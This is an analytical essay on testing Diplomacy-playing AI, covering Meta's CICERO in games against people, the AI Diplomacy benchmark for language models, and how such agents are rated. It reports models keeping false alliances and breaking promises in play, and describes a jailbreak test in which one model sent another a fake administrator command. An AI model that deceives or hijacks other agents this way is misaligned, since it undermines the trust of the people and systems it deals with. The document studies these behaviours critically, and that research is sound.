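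They also drew a lesson for AI as a whole: machine learning might achieve more inside carefully structured systems like CICERO than in ever larger general models. Their narrower prediction has held up better. Duffy and colleagues' software, a newer Diplomacy project, uses almost nothing of CICERO's architecture, but it relies on general-purpose language models instead.

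## The case that planning, not talk, won CICERO's games

In 2024 Wongkamjan and colleagues published an independent test of CICERO that examined its conversations as well as its results. They ran 24 games between CICERO and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play, and recorded what players planned before talking, what they said, and what they then ordered. They conclude that CICERO plans better than the people it beats but communicates worse. Readers often also conclude from the study that the messages hardly mattered to the wins, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

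### Two dozen games against a known machine

The team recruited players on Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Over the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. Games typically ran for 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each, twice as long as in Meta's league. The players knew from the start that they would play against a machine, but not which powers it controlled.

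Before any talk each turn, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. They then marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, marked every message they received as true or false, and guessed which opponents were machines. The games produced 27,665 messages. CICERO sent about 205 per seat and people sent about 107.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held 59% of the seats. If all seats had been equally strong, its copies would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about one time in a hundred. So CICERO did play better than its opponents, but by a smaller margin than its 20 wins suggest. The average number of supply centres at the end of the game is a more informative measure.

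| Power | People | CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

CICERO did better with every power, so luck in the draw of powers does not explain its lead. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up when a power needs armies and fleets to work together, as Italy does, and fall behind with a mostly land-based power like Austria. Turkey doesn't fit this explanation, because it starts with the same two armies and one fleet as Italy, yet CICERO's lead there averages almost six centres. Some of these averages also come from very few games, with only five people playing England.

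The study's design may also have helped CICERO. A person typically faced four copies of it, and all four used the same model to predict how everyone would move, so they could coordinate their orders with little discussion. In Meta's league, a single CICERO had the harder task of working with six strangers.

### Turning messages into moves

To check 27,665 messages against players' orders, the team needed a program to identify the moves each message referred to. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of the actions it mentions and who does what to whom. Diplomacy messages are difficult to interpret because players leave out whatever the map already shows. If England offers to support Germany "there", a reader needs to see the board to know that "there" is Sweden and that the offer concerns England's fleet in Norway.

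Human annotators wrote graphs for 8,878 utterances from earlier games between people. About half of the utterances expressed no intention to move anything, and only 598 contained full information about a move. The team trained a parser on these examples and scored it with SMATCH, which measures the overlap between the parser's graph and the annotator's on a scale from 0 to 100. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8, and training on Diplomacy messages raised this to 61.9. Giving the parser the names of the sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and some abbreviations with full names, raised it to 66.6. About a third of the content was still wrong or missing.

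The team then defined two events using three terms: the orders a player planned before the conversation (P), the orders the player finally submitted (F), and a move mentioned in a message (m).

- **Broken commitment:** the player promised m, or agreed to it, and m is not in F.
- **Persuasion:** someone else suggested m to the player, m is in F, and m was not in P.

Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany sends the fleet to Sweden. This counts as persuasion by England. The researchers took each human player's original plan from the orders the player entered before talking, and CICERO's from the logged intents that controlled its messages.

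Experts checked 4,792 messages by hand to test the program and found 28 broken commitments. The program caught 20 of them but also wrongly flagged 19 other messages, so about half its flags were false alarms. It did better on persuasion, where 81% of its flags were correct and it found 72% of the cases.

One false alarm came from a conditional promise. Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia and flagged Italy for not moving there. A bare "Sure" could also cause it to produce a move that nobody had mentioned. The program also cannot detect false friendship, because a player who agrees to an alliance while planning an attack has not named an order that it can check.

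### Persuasion, lies and suspicion

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

The persuasion figures are the best evidence that CICERO was a weaker negotiator than its opponents. People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. At that rate, people made about 180 attempts to persuade each other, and about 38 (21%) worked. CICERO made about 560 attempts to persuade people, and about 61 (11%) worked. A difference that large is unlikely to be noise, though attempts within one game are not independent.

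Suspicion, rather than less eloquent messages, may explain CICERO's lower success rate. The players knew that machines were present and were trying to identify them. If they discounted advice from any power they suspected, CICERO would have persuaded fewer people even with the same words. Meta's team had kept its own games blind to avoid this bias. The 10.9% is therefore a fair estimate of how persuasive CICERO is when people know it may be a machine, but it is possibly too low for the league. CICERO also sent almost twice as many messages per seat as people did, so the gap in total influence over a game was smaller than the gap in success rates.

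The definition may make CICERO look harder to persuade than it is. CICERO begins each turn by calculating good orders, so its plan may already include a sensible suggestion. The suggestion then counts as a failure because CICERO has nothing to change. A person with a vague or poor plan has more room to be persuaded. The definition also counts some coincidences as persuasion, since players sometimes switch to a suggested move for their own reasons.

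People marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people, yet the program flagged CICERO for fewer broken commitments. The flagged rates are so low that false alarms could distort the comparison. In the expert check, the program wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 honest messages, or 0.4%. If it made this mistake equally often for everyone, false alarms would account for about half of CICERO's rate towards people but only a quarter of the rate between people, and the true gap would be wider than it looks. If people write more of the clipped replies that confuse the parser, their rate is too high and the gap is narrower. CICERO probably did break its word less often, but how much less is unknown.

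People were poor at detecting each other's lies too. Players marked 45 of their messages to other people as deliberate lies. The recipients caught five of these and made 157 false accusations.

Human players lied more to CICERO than to each other, in 5.3% of messages compared with 2.0%. These rates are calculated from the paper's figures of 3.7% and 0.6%, which are shares of all the messages that people sent. The paper's figures exaggerate the difference because people wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players lied more to CICERO because they believed it held no grudges, a weakness that Mowshowitz had noticed in 2022.

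In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California news article, study co-author Jonathan May goes further than the paper, calling what CICERO says over a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". For specific moves, this is hard to reconcile with the study's own count, in which CICERO's stated orders matched its actual ones at least as often as people's did. His criticism fits better if he means the general talk about alliances and long-term plans, which CICERO's planner did not control.

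### How well players spotted the machine

The team measured players' guesses with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of powers marked as CICERO that really were CICERO with the share of CICEROs that the player found. The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. Even first-time opponents reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify CICERO once they know such agents exist.

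The final score is less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were CICERO. A player who marked everyone as a machine would find every CICERO and be right about two times in three, for an F-score of around 0.8. The rise in the score over the game might reflect better detection or growing suspicion of everybody. Players agreed that they could identify all the AIs in only 29% of 42 survey responses, and disagreed in 33%.

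Still, these players were clearly warier than those in Meta's league, where nobody voiced a suspicion during play. They were also less satisfied with the AIs than with people. Just over half disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed when asked about other players. About 45% agreed that people had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AIs had.

### Three talking copies and four silent ones

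None of this shows how much CICERO's messages contributed to its wins. A player can be a mediocre negotiator and still need to negotiate. For that question the study relies on 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers. In each game, the team let three randomly chosen copies send messages and kept the other four silent. The three talkers used one of these kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

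- CICERO's normal messages;
- only those messages that the parser recognised as being about game actions;
- random messages from old human games, matched for sender, recipient and year but otherwise unrelated to the position.

The team then used a regression to estimate how a copy's power and its kind of message affected its final number of centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best messages, those limited to game actions, added 0.2 centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By the paper's comparison, the effect of the power was 14 times that of the best messages. Neither the messages limited to game actions nor CICERO's full range of language did significantly better than random messages.

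The study cites this as evidence that tactics drive CICERO's performance. But powers are assigned by chance, and all seven copies had the same planner, so the games varied the starting position and the messages while holding planning skill constant. They can show that a good starting position matters more than good messages, but not that good planning does.

The factor of 14 is also uncertain, because its denominator is an estimate that could be zero or as high as 0.9 centres. An average player ends with just under five centres, so 0.9 more would be a gain of almost a fifth, and France's advantage would be only about three times that gain.

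Using random messages as the baseline is also a problem, because even an irrelevant message signals that the sender is willing to talk. If most of the benefit of press comes from that signal, the random group gets it too, and the comparison doesn't measure it. Lee reports that limiting CICERO's communication, in some games to silence, made no significant difference to its score, but doesn't mention that its opponents were other copies of CICERO.

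Those copies are about the least responsive audience a researcher could choose. They learned the same conventions from the same human games, so each can predict much of what the others will do before anyone sends a message. In the games with people, copies persuaded each other only 7% of the time, a third of the rate between humans. In the 2022 supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Meta's team had already reported that sending more messages made a negligible difference against CICERO but a huge one against agents that merely imitate people, among whom silent agents did badly. The team concluded that games against other agents are a limited way to evaluate an agent's dialogue. Human opponents might fall anywhere between these extremes.

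### How much of an advantage is France?

Human players also have an advantage as France. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite Richard Sharp's 1978 book on Diplomacy, which describes France as the easiest power to play. *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy*, an analysis of games between people, ranks France first by average Hall of Fame points, which reward both wins and draws.

Other counts differ on who is best. *The Statistician*, a column on Diplomacy records, points out that the answer depends on whether we count solos, all wins and draws together, or points. In *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*, a webDiplomacy forum discussion, one player cites figures in which Russia has the most solos but few draws.

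People also respond to France's reputation. In *The Anti-France Meta*, a post on the same forum, Chaqa (2019) describes a fashion for attacking France from the start, in which England moves into the Channel, Germany moves on Burgundy or helps England, and Italy heads west. The habit had spread through games with and without messages. France's head start therefore depends on what the other players have learned to expect, and the figure of 2.8 centres is for games among copies of CICERO. In a study that compares a few games played with different powers, the luck of being assigned a strong power can easily look like skill, so the table of human and CICERO results above is more informative than the win count.

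### Evidence from Meta's own league

Meta's supplement contains a comparison that both sides of this dispute could use. It counts how often players supported each other's units in the 40 league games CICERO played with people. For each turn, the team compared the orders CICERO submitted with those it would have chosen before anyone sent a message that turn, and with those that Diplodocus-High, a strong no-press agent, would have chosen. The last row gives the average for the human players in the same games.

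| Orders | Supports given to other players' units | Supports that changed the outcome | Supports given to other players' moves | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO, as played | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| CICERO, before the turn's dialogue | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

All figures are averages per game. A support move is coordinated when the supported player actually makes the move. The columns for coordinated supports and for supports that changed the outcome count both support given and support received. Diplodocus-High gives the most support, but much of it goes to moves that are never made, because it can't communicate with its neighbours to learn their plans. With dialogue, CICERO took part in about one more coordinated support every two games, 25% more than its orders before the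 dialogue would have produced. This increase closes a little over a third of the gap to the human players.

Half a support per game is a small number, but one support can decide who gets a centre. In the earlier scoring example, the third-placed player would go from 15.1% to 21.1% by taking one centre from the leader. Not every successful support gains a centre, and in some of these cases the partner benefited rather than CICERO. Even so, a few extra supports over a campaign could plausibly change CICERO's average score noticeably.

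The comparison probably misses part of the effect of talk. The "before dialogue" orders come from positions that CICERO had reached by talking in earlier turns, with whatever goodwill it had built up. An agreement to leave a border alone produces no supports, though it may free several units to act elsewhere. But the table gives no margins of error, and the gain over 40 games is from 83 coordinated supports to 104.

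Strangers adjusted their orders to CICERO's, or CICERO to theirs, in ways that its plan before the conversation would not have included. This is hard to reconcile with the view that CICERO's messages had no effect on play. Meta's claim that CICERO cooperated at a human level is also somewhat weakened, because the people it played with coordinated 35% more often than it did.

### Which experiment would separate the two

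Meta's league had no comparison without messages. Simply silencing CICERO would leave two possible explanations for a drop in its score: it might have lost useful agreements, or its neighbours might have attacked it because it never answered them. In one conversation reprinted by Wongkamjan and colleagues, a player complains to an ally, "It's very hard to coordinate with silence."

A better experiment would therefore have at least four versions of CICERO, each playing alone against six people who don't know which version they have met:

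| Version | Orders | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Full CICERO | From the planner | Normal |
| Polite CICERO | From the planner | Friendly replies with no proposals or information |
| Silent CICERO | From the planner | None |
| Weak planner | Copied from typical human play | Normal, matched to those orders |

Comparing full CICERO with the polite version would show how much its proposals and information help, and comparing it with the weak planner would show how much its planning helps. The difference between the polite and silent versions would show how much ignoring people hurts its results. Planning and talk may both turn out to be necessary, in which case it makes little sense to ask which one won the games.

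Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In an appendix, Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a smaller one, in which CICERO would play five to ten more games against people while sending only messages about moves, to see whether it kept winning at the same rate. That would have been too few games for a clear answer. If CICERO again filled 59% of the seats and the restriction removed its entire advantage over people, it would still win eight or more games out of ten about 15% of the time. Wongkamjan's 2025 CV lists two later papers on Diplomacy and further work in progress, but not these games.

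A likely reason is the amount of people's time needed. If an agent's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 45 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its average score from 26% to 14%. To detect a fall from 26% to 20%, they would need about 175 games with each version, or some 1,900 hours of people's time per version at the pace of Meta's league.

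One of the two later papers in that CV, *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses CICERO's value model to flag proposals between players that look too good to be true. The other, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the missing experiment. Gu and colleagues turned CICERO into an adviser for human players, some of them complete beginners. In each turn of 12 games, they randomly gave each player advice on moves, on messages, on both or on neither, and recorded how many centres the player gained or lost.

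Players did best with advice on both moves and messages. Advice on moves alone helped slightly, but players did worse with advice on messages alone than with no advice. We would expect this if CICERO's messages are useful mainly as part of its plan. This is the only randomised evidence of its kind from games that include people.

The trial is weak evidence about CICERO's own games, though. Beginners accepted 33% of the suggested moves and 6% of the suggested messages, and experienced players accepted 6% of the moves and 3% of the messages, so most of the suggested messages were never sent. Gu and colleagues also measured results turn by turn, while an alliance may take years of game time to benefit a player. But randomising within a game takes much less work than playing hundreds of new ones. A researcher could let CICERO play normally but block its messages to one randomly chosen neighbour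 each turn, then check whether that neighbour became more likely to attack.

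## The case for tournaments played only by language models

Testing several versions of CICERO against people would take thousands of hours of their time. Games among language models don't require any human time, so a researcher can run twenty, change one sentence of the instructions and run twenty more. The builders of such games also think that a long contest in which models bargain and compete brings out planning and deceit that a list of questions with fixed answers can't.

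Much of this case comes from Alex Duffy, who built *AI Diplomacy* for the media company Every. Every launched it in June 2025. Duffy, Samuel Paech and others then turned it into a research tool, which they first described in August 2025. They call it a harness, meaning software that runs the game for the models and scores it.

### Why the builders chose a game

In his launch essay for Every, Duffy argues that the usual tests have become too easy for models. Models ace exams that researchers once considered hard, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had recently taken down its popular leaderboard. Diplomacy is less likely to become too easy, because a researcher can always seat stronger opponents. *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*, an Every newsletter promoting the project, contrasts tests of knowledge with a test of "judgment under pressure".

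The builders also wanted the results to make sense to people outside AI. A war on a map is easy to watch, and Every showed the models' messages and the reasoning behind each move. Good Start Labs, which maintains the code, says in *AI Research Through Gaming* that it aims to build benchmarks "that feel like sports".

Duffy and colleagues give more technical reasons. Opponents react to what a model does, and the model has to keep its plans and what it tells other players consistent over many turns and several conversations. The game requires both tactics and persuasion, but its rules still define a clear winner. The researchers also argue that the game is too open-ended for a model to succeed by memorising answers.

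Duffy thinks the choice of test matters because AI companies train for whatever people measure. If a model does something well one time in ten, he writes, its developer can train the next one on those successes until it does well nine times in ten. This is a good reason to choose tests carefully, but it raises a problem for Diplomacy. According to the subtitle of his essay, the best results came from models that learned to lie, deceive and betray. A company that trained its models to win this game would also be teaching them to do this, unless it scored honesty separately.

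### Eighteen models on a public stream

The company Every entered 18 models in its Diplomacy tournament, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. Each game had seven of them playing under the usual rules. Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. The company says it ran dozens of games, lasting up to 36 hours each, and it streamed them on Twitch.

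The project's launch statement credits o3 with "lying and backstabbing its way to victory". Alfaro reports in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns. Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing, and Duffy describes Claude as often choosing peace over victory. R1 role-played heavily and opened one game with the unprompted threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight".

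Duffy presents these as the models' personalities. The behaviour appears in the transcripts, but it may depend heavily on the instructions. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that a more aggressive prompt turned GPT-5, a later entrant, "from a patsy into a formidable contender". A description of GPT-5's personality written before that change would have needed rewriting afterwards. Alfaro compares the project to a Rorschach test that exposes viewers' projections as well as the models' training.

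The models' own ratings give some support to the portrait of Claude. Duffy and colleagues asked models to rate their relationships with the other powers, and nearly all of them rated more powers as enemies as they gained centres. Claude Opus 4 was the exception. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a stream, though it covers ratings rather than betrayals.

### How the harness runs a turn

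A language model can't see a board, so Duffy and colleagues convert everything into text. A turn goes as follows.

1. A program reads the position from a Diplomacy game engine and writes it out. For each of the model's units, it lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres the model doesn't hold, with a route to each. It adds recent orders and their results.
2. The model also receives its current goals, its private diary and its ratings of the other powers, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.
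3. All seven models write messages at the same time, to any of the others or to everyone. The benchmark has three such rounds per turn.
4. Each model writes a private summary of the talks. It notes what it agreed to, what it intends to order and whether it means to keep its agreements, and it updates its goals and ratings. The instructions warn that it won't see the full conversation again when it chooses its orders.
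5. The model reasons about the position and submits orders in standard notation. The prompt lists the legal moves.
6. The engine checks the orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or submits something unusable, the harness asks again. If that fails, the unit holds, or in negotiation the model stays silent.

The private summary is an advantage over most human games. If a model writes before giving its orders that it won't honour an agreement, we can tell a planned betrayal from a late change of mind. But asking the model about its agreements every turn may also change its behaviour, since the question reminds it that it can break them.

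The benchmark's prompts are not neutral, although the team kept them simple to avoid biasing the models. They tell each model to achieve "world domination" by controlling 18 centres and to expand aggressively. A model that attacks its neighbours is therefore partly following instructions that a peaceful model does not fully follow.

A text description of the board can also introduce errors that a player looking at a map would avoid. The paper's sample description of an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it isn't, and routes the army to Vienna through Bohemia although Tyrolia borders Vienna. If the program makes these mistakes too, and they aren't just in the illustration, models lose some points because they are given wrong information about the board.

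### Twenty games as France

In the benchmark, the tested model always plays France, which is a strong power for both people and copies of CICERO. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, play the other powers. Each tested model plays 20 games, which stop at the end of 1925 unless a power wins earlier. Fixing the power and the opponents removes two sources of luck, so 20 games compare models more precisely than they would with random seats.

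The team scores each game with its own formula:

game score = Y + C + W × (Yₘₐₓ − Y_win)

Y is the year France is eliminated, or the final year if it survives, and C is the number of centres it holds at that point. W is 1 if France wins and 0 otherwise. The published scores fit the formula only if Y is counted from 1900, which makes surviving to 1925 worth 25 points.

| France's result | Calculation | Score |
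|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1912 | 12 + 0 | 12 |
| Survives to 1925 with 6 centres | 25 + 6 | 31 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centres | 25 + 17 | 42 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 10 | 53 |

The paper lists twelve models' results and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals.

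| Model | Game score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
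| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The benchmark clearly separates the top six models from the bottom five, but the order within the top six could be luck. Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better. Among the models with known sizes in the table, scores rise from 29.4 at 12 billion parameters to 31.1 at 24 billion, 31.6 at 30 billion and 38.1 at 70 billion, but the model with 235 billion scores only 35.4. Diplomacy scores have a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena ratings, so the ratings account for about 42% of the variation in scores. Llama 3.3 finishes in the top group despite having the lowest rating of the twelve.

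The team also remark that the gaps between models are smaller than on ordinary language tests, and suggest that strategic reasoning may level off early as models grow. A simpler explanation is the scoring formula, since most of every score in the table is the 25 points for lasting until 1925. After subtracting those points, o3 has 16.2, nearly four times Gemma's 4.4.

The results support the claim that models had not saturated the test in 2025. A model that won all its games would average at least 43, and no model averaged that much, even when playing France against six copies of a small model. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from it whether the claim is still true.

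Part of the difficulty is giving legal orders. The engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. At 10%, a player with ten units loses the use of one every turn on average. Most models made more of these mistakes as they gained units, though o3 made hardly any more. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the notation as much as bad strategy.

Running the benchmark cost from $15 for Mistral Small to $250 for o3. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid players a total of at least $4,800 for 24 games between CICERO and people.

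### Does talking hold o3 back?

Because the games cost little to run, Duffy and colleagues could also test models in no-press games, which have no messages. Meta never ran that comparison in its human league. The team's two top scorers were o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had grown large, but were much less friendly to Kimi-K2. The team guessed that friendship might slow o3 down by making it reluctant to take centres from its allies, so they ran both models again without messages.

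| Games | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equal. The team concludes that o3 is the stronger player when negotiated obligations don't constrain it.

The table doesn't prove that talking wiped out o3's lead, even though the lead is statistically significant only without messages. The lead changed by about 2.5 points, and the p-values imply margins of error wide enough that a change this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Even if the lead did shrink, the reason is unclear. Kimi-K2 may have gained from its threats while o3 lost nothing by its friendships. Each model's own scores with and without messages would help show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the gaps between the models.

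More games could settle the first point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.5 points, the team would need roughly 200 games per model in each condition. With messages, that would cost about $2,500 for o3. This is the best example of the advantage of all-model games, because the same experiment with people would be impractical.

### What a change of instructions can do

Even single benchmark games are slow to run many times, so the team also replayed individual turns, a method they call Critical State Analysis. They save a position, change one thing, and play the same turn 30 to 120 times. This processes about one eightieth as much text as playing whole games, and 120 replays cost less than $10.

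The team first used games played only by language models to find out how to present Diplomacy to them. With Devstral-Small playing every power, three changes led to more successful orders: repeating the possible moves in a short list, explaining support with twelve examples, and leaving out the orders from earlier turns. The last is surprising because a good player would want that history, but the team had seen models being swayed by their own earlier orders. The support examples mostly improved ordinary moves rather than support itself.

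The researchers then revised the prompt three times to try to make the models less passive. Mistral-Small at first ordered 58.9% of its units to hold. This fell to 45.8% with a prompt that ranked its own attacks above helping allies, and to 40.8% with a warning that nearly every hold wastes a turn. The final version told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and made it name the centres it would capture, which reduced holds to 24.1%.

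The final prompt also improved results. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with it and three out of ten without it. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few games, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

Duffy and colleagues welcome this result because it means a small model can play far better without further training. But it also makes models harder to rank. If one paragraph in the prompt can triple a model's wins, the benchmark measures how well each model plays under a particular prompt, and a model that plays worse with simple instructions may be no worse a strategist than one that doesn't.

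### Winning over six hostile powers

Replaying a turn can also isolate persuasion. In a position from spring 1920, all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to improve its standing. The team told the model playing Turkey to use one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. The jailbreak was disguised as a compulsory command from an administrator and ordered the recipient to reply "Yes, my liege". DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each played Turkey 20 times with each method, and Mistral-Small played the other six powers.

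An attempt counted as a success if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the new rating was only "unfriendly". Lies succeeded 11% of the time and the jailbreak 31%. Lies and apologies both did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. The jailbreak also moved ratings more than twice as far as the next best method. Gemini and R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the jailbreak.

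The experiment usefully showed that a model can take over another's judgement with a false command, which a test made up of separate questions would not have revealed. But it has two weaknesses as a measure of diplomacy. First, the outcome is a label in a model's private notes, and the team didn't check whether the powers that softened towards Turkey also stopped attacking it. Second, all the listeners were copies of one small model. The conference version of the paper therefore limits its warning to the vulnerability of Mistral-Small "and possibly other models", where the first version referred to models in general.

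### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the promises in messages sent by the model playing France. A second copy of GPT-4o then judged from the next set of orders whether the model had kept each promise. The team did this for eight games with each of four models.

The team call the result a betrayal rate, but like the count of broken commitments in CICERO's games, it includes honest failures to keep a promise. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures. The first of these weights the four kinds of promise by how often each model made them, and the second applies Kimi-K2's proportions to every model.

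| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises | All, with Kimi-K2's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 44% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 46% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51% | 51% |

Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises, partly because nearly half of them were promises to join an attack, which all four models usually broke. With the same mix of promises, Mistral-Small would have broken a larger share than Kimi-K2. Its 78.1% figure is uncertain, however, because it made few promises to join attacks. Gemini was the most reliable with or without this adjustment for the mix.

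The team think this pattern shows that models understand strategy, because they keep promises that require little of them and break those that tie up their units. But some of the broken promises are probably mistakes in writing orders. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and under the simple prompt some models ordered more than half their units to hold. To keep a promise of support, a model must write a complicated order correctly, and the harness's list of possible orders leaves out support for other players' units.

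The judging adds further uncertainty. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All three were GPT-4o with different settings, so the check shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent but doesn't show whether its judgments are correct.

Intent is clearer in individual games. In one, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied. France invaded anyway in 1908, and its diary shows it planning to take Rome from the position it had gained. In another game, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking. Turkey passed on information about Italy as a final gift and was eliminated by the end of 1905.

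Duffy and colleagues infer that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. But Kimi-K2 was playing a large France in the game against the weak opponent and a small Turkey in the game against the strong one, so it may have been responding to its own position instead. Replaying the same turn with o3 and Devstral-Small swapped would test this, and the harness makes that easy.

### Other tournaments in 2026

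Later work suggests that the link between size and skill is less general. *SocialGym* (2026) put ten models through 18 competitive games, with 1,012 episodes for each model. In three of its five families of games, the models' ranking differed from the overall ranking, and larger models were not consistently better. A single rating could also hide large differences between roles. One model was rated 1050 as a spy, near the middle of the ranking, but 603 on the side trying to expose the spies, the lowest of any model. The researchers suspect that current training improves general reasoning and the ability to guess what others think more than it improves strategic play.

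Researchers have also used stronger opponents. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used Diplomacy as one test of agents built on an eight-billion-parameter model, and their opponents were played by GPT-5.4 instead of a small model. This keeps the game difficult, but the scores can't be compared with those from the Devstral-Small benchmark.

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a third-party page that compares AI tests, ranks 15 models. CodeSOTA doesn't state who the opponents were, how many games each model played or what its percentages measure, so the ranking is no basis for comparing models.

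In Softmax's league *Cogplomacy*, which had reached its 475th round by October 2026, entrants submit only a prompt, and Claude plays all seven seats, each under a different entrant's instructions. The ratings, which then ran from 850 to 1158, therefore compare the entrants' strategies rather than models. Players can attach a formal pledge to a message, for example to keep out of a region or to support someone, and the software checks it against their orders, which is a neater way to catch broken promises than asking another model to judge. If a player breaks a pledge, the league records a "stab" and marks it on the map. The software doesn't check promises made in ordinary prose, so a player who plans to lie can avoid making formal pledges.

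## Whether there is one playing strength in a seven-player game

Ranking players in a tournament means assuming that each has a single strength, so that a stronger player does better than a weaker one no matter who else is playing. This is close to true in two-player games such as chess, for a mathematical reason that no longer holds with three or more players. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Meta tested how much this matters in Diplomacy, mostly in no-press games. Some of their agents did very well against one group of opponents and very badly against another.

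### Why two players are a special case

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* gives a small example that resembles many moments in Diplomacy when each side has to guess what the other will do. Player A picks a row, player B picks a column, and the number in that cell is what A wins from B.

| | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
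| A plays a₁ | −1 | 2 |
| A plays a₂ | 1 | −3 |

If A always plays a₁, B can answer with b₁ and A loses 1 every time. If A always plays a₂, B can answer with b₂ and A loses 3. A does better by mixing the two. If A plays a₁ with probability p, A's average result is

against b₁: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

against b₂: 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

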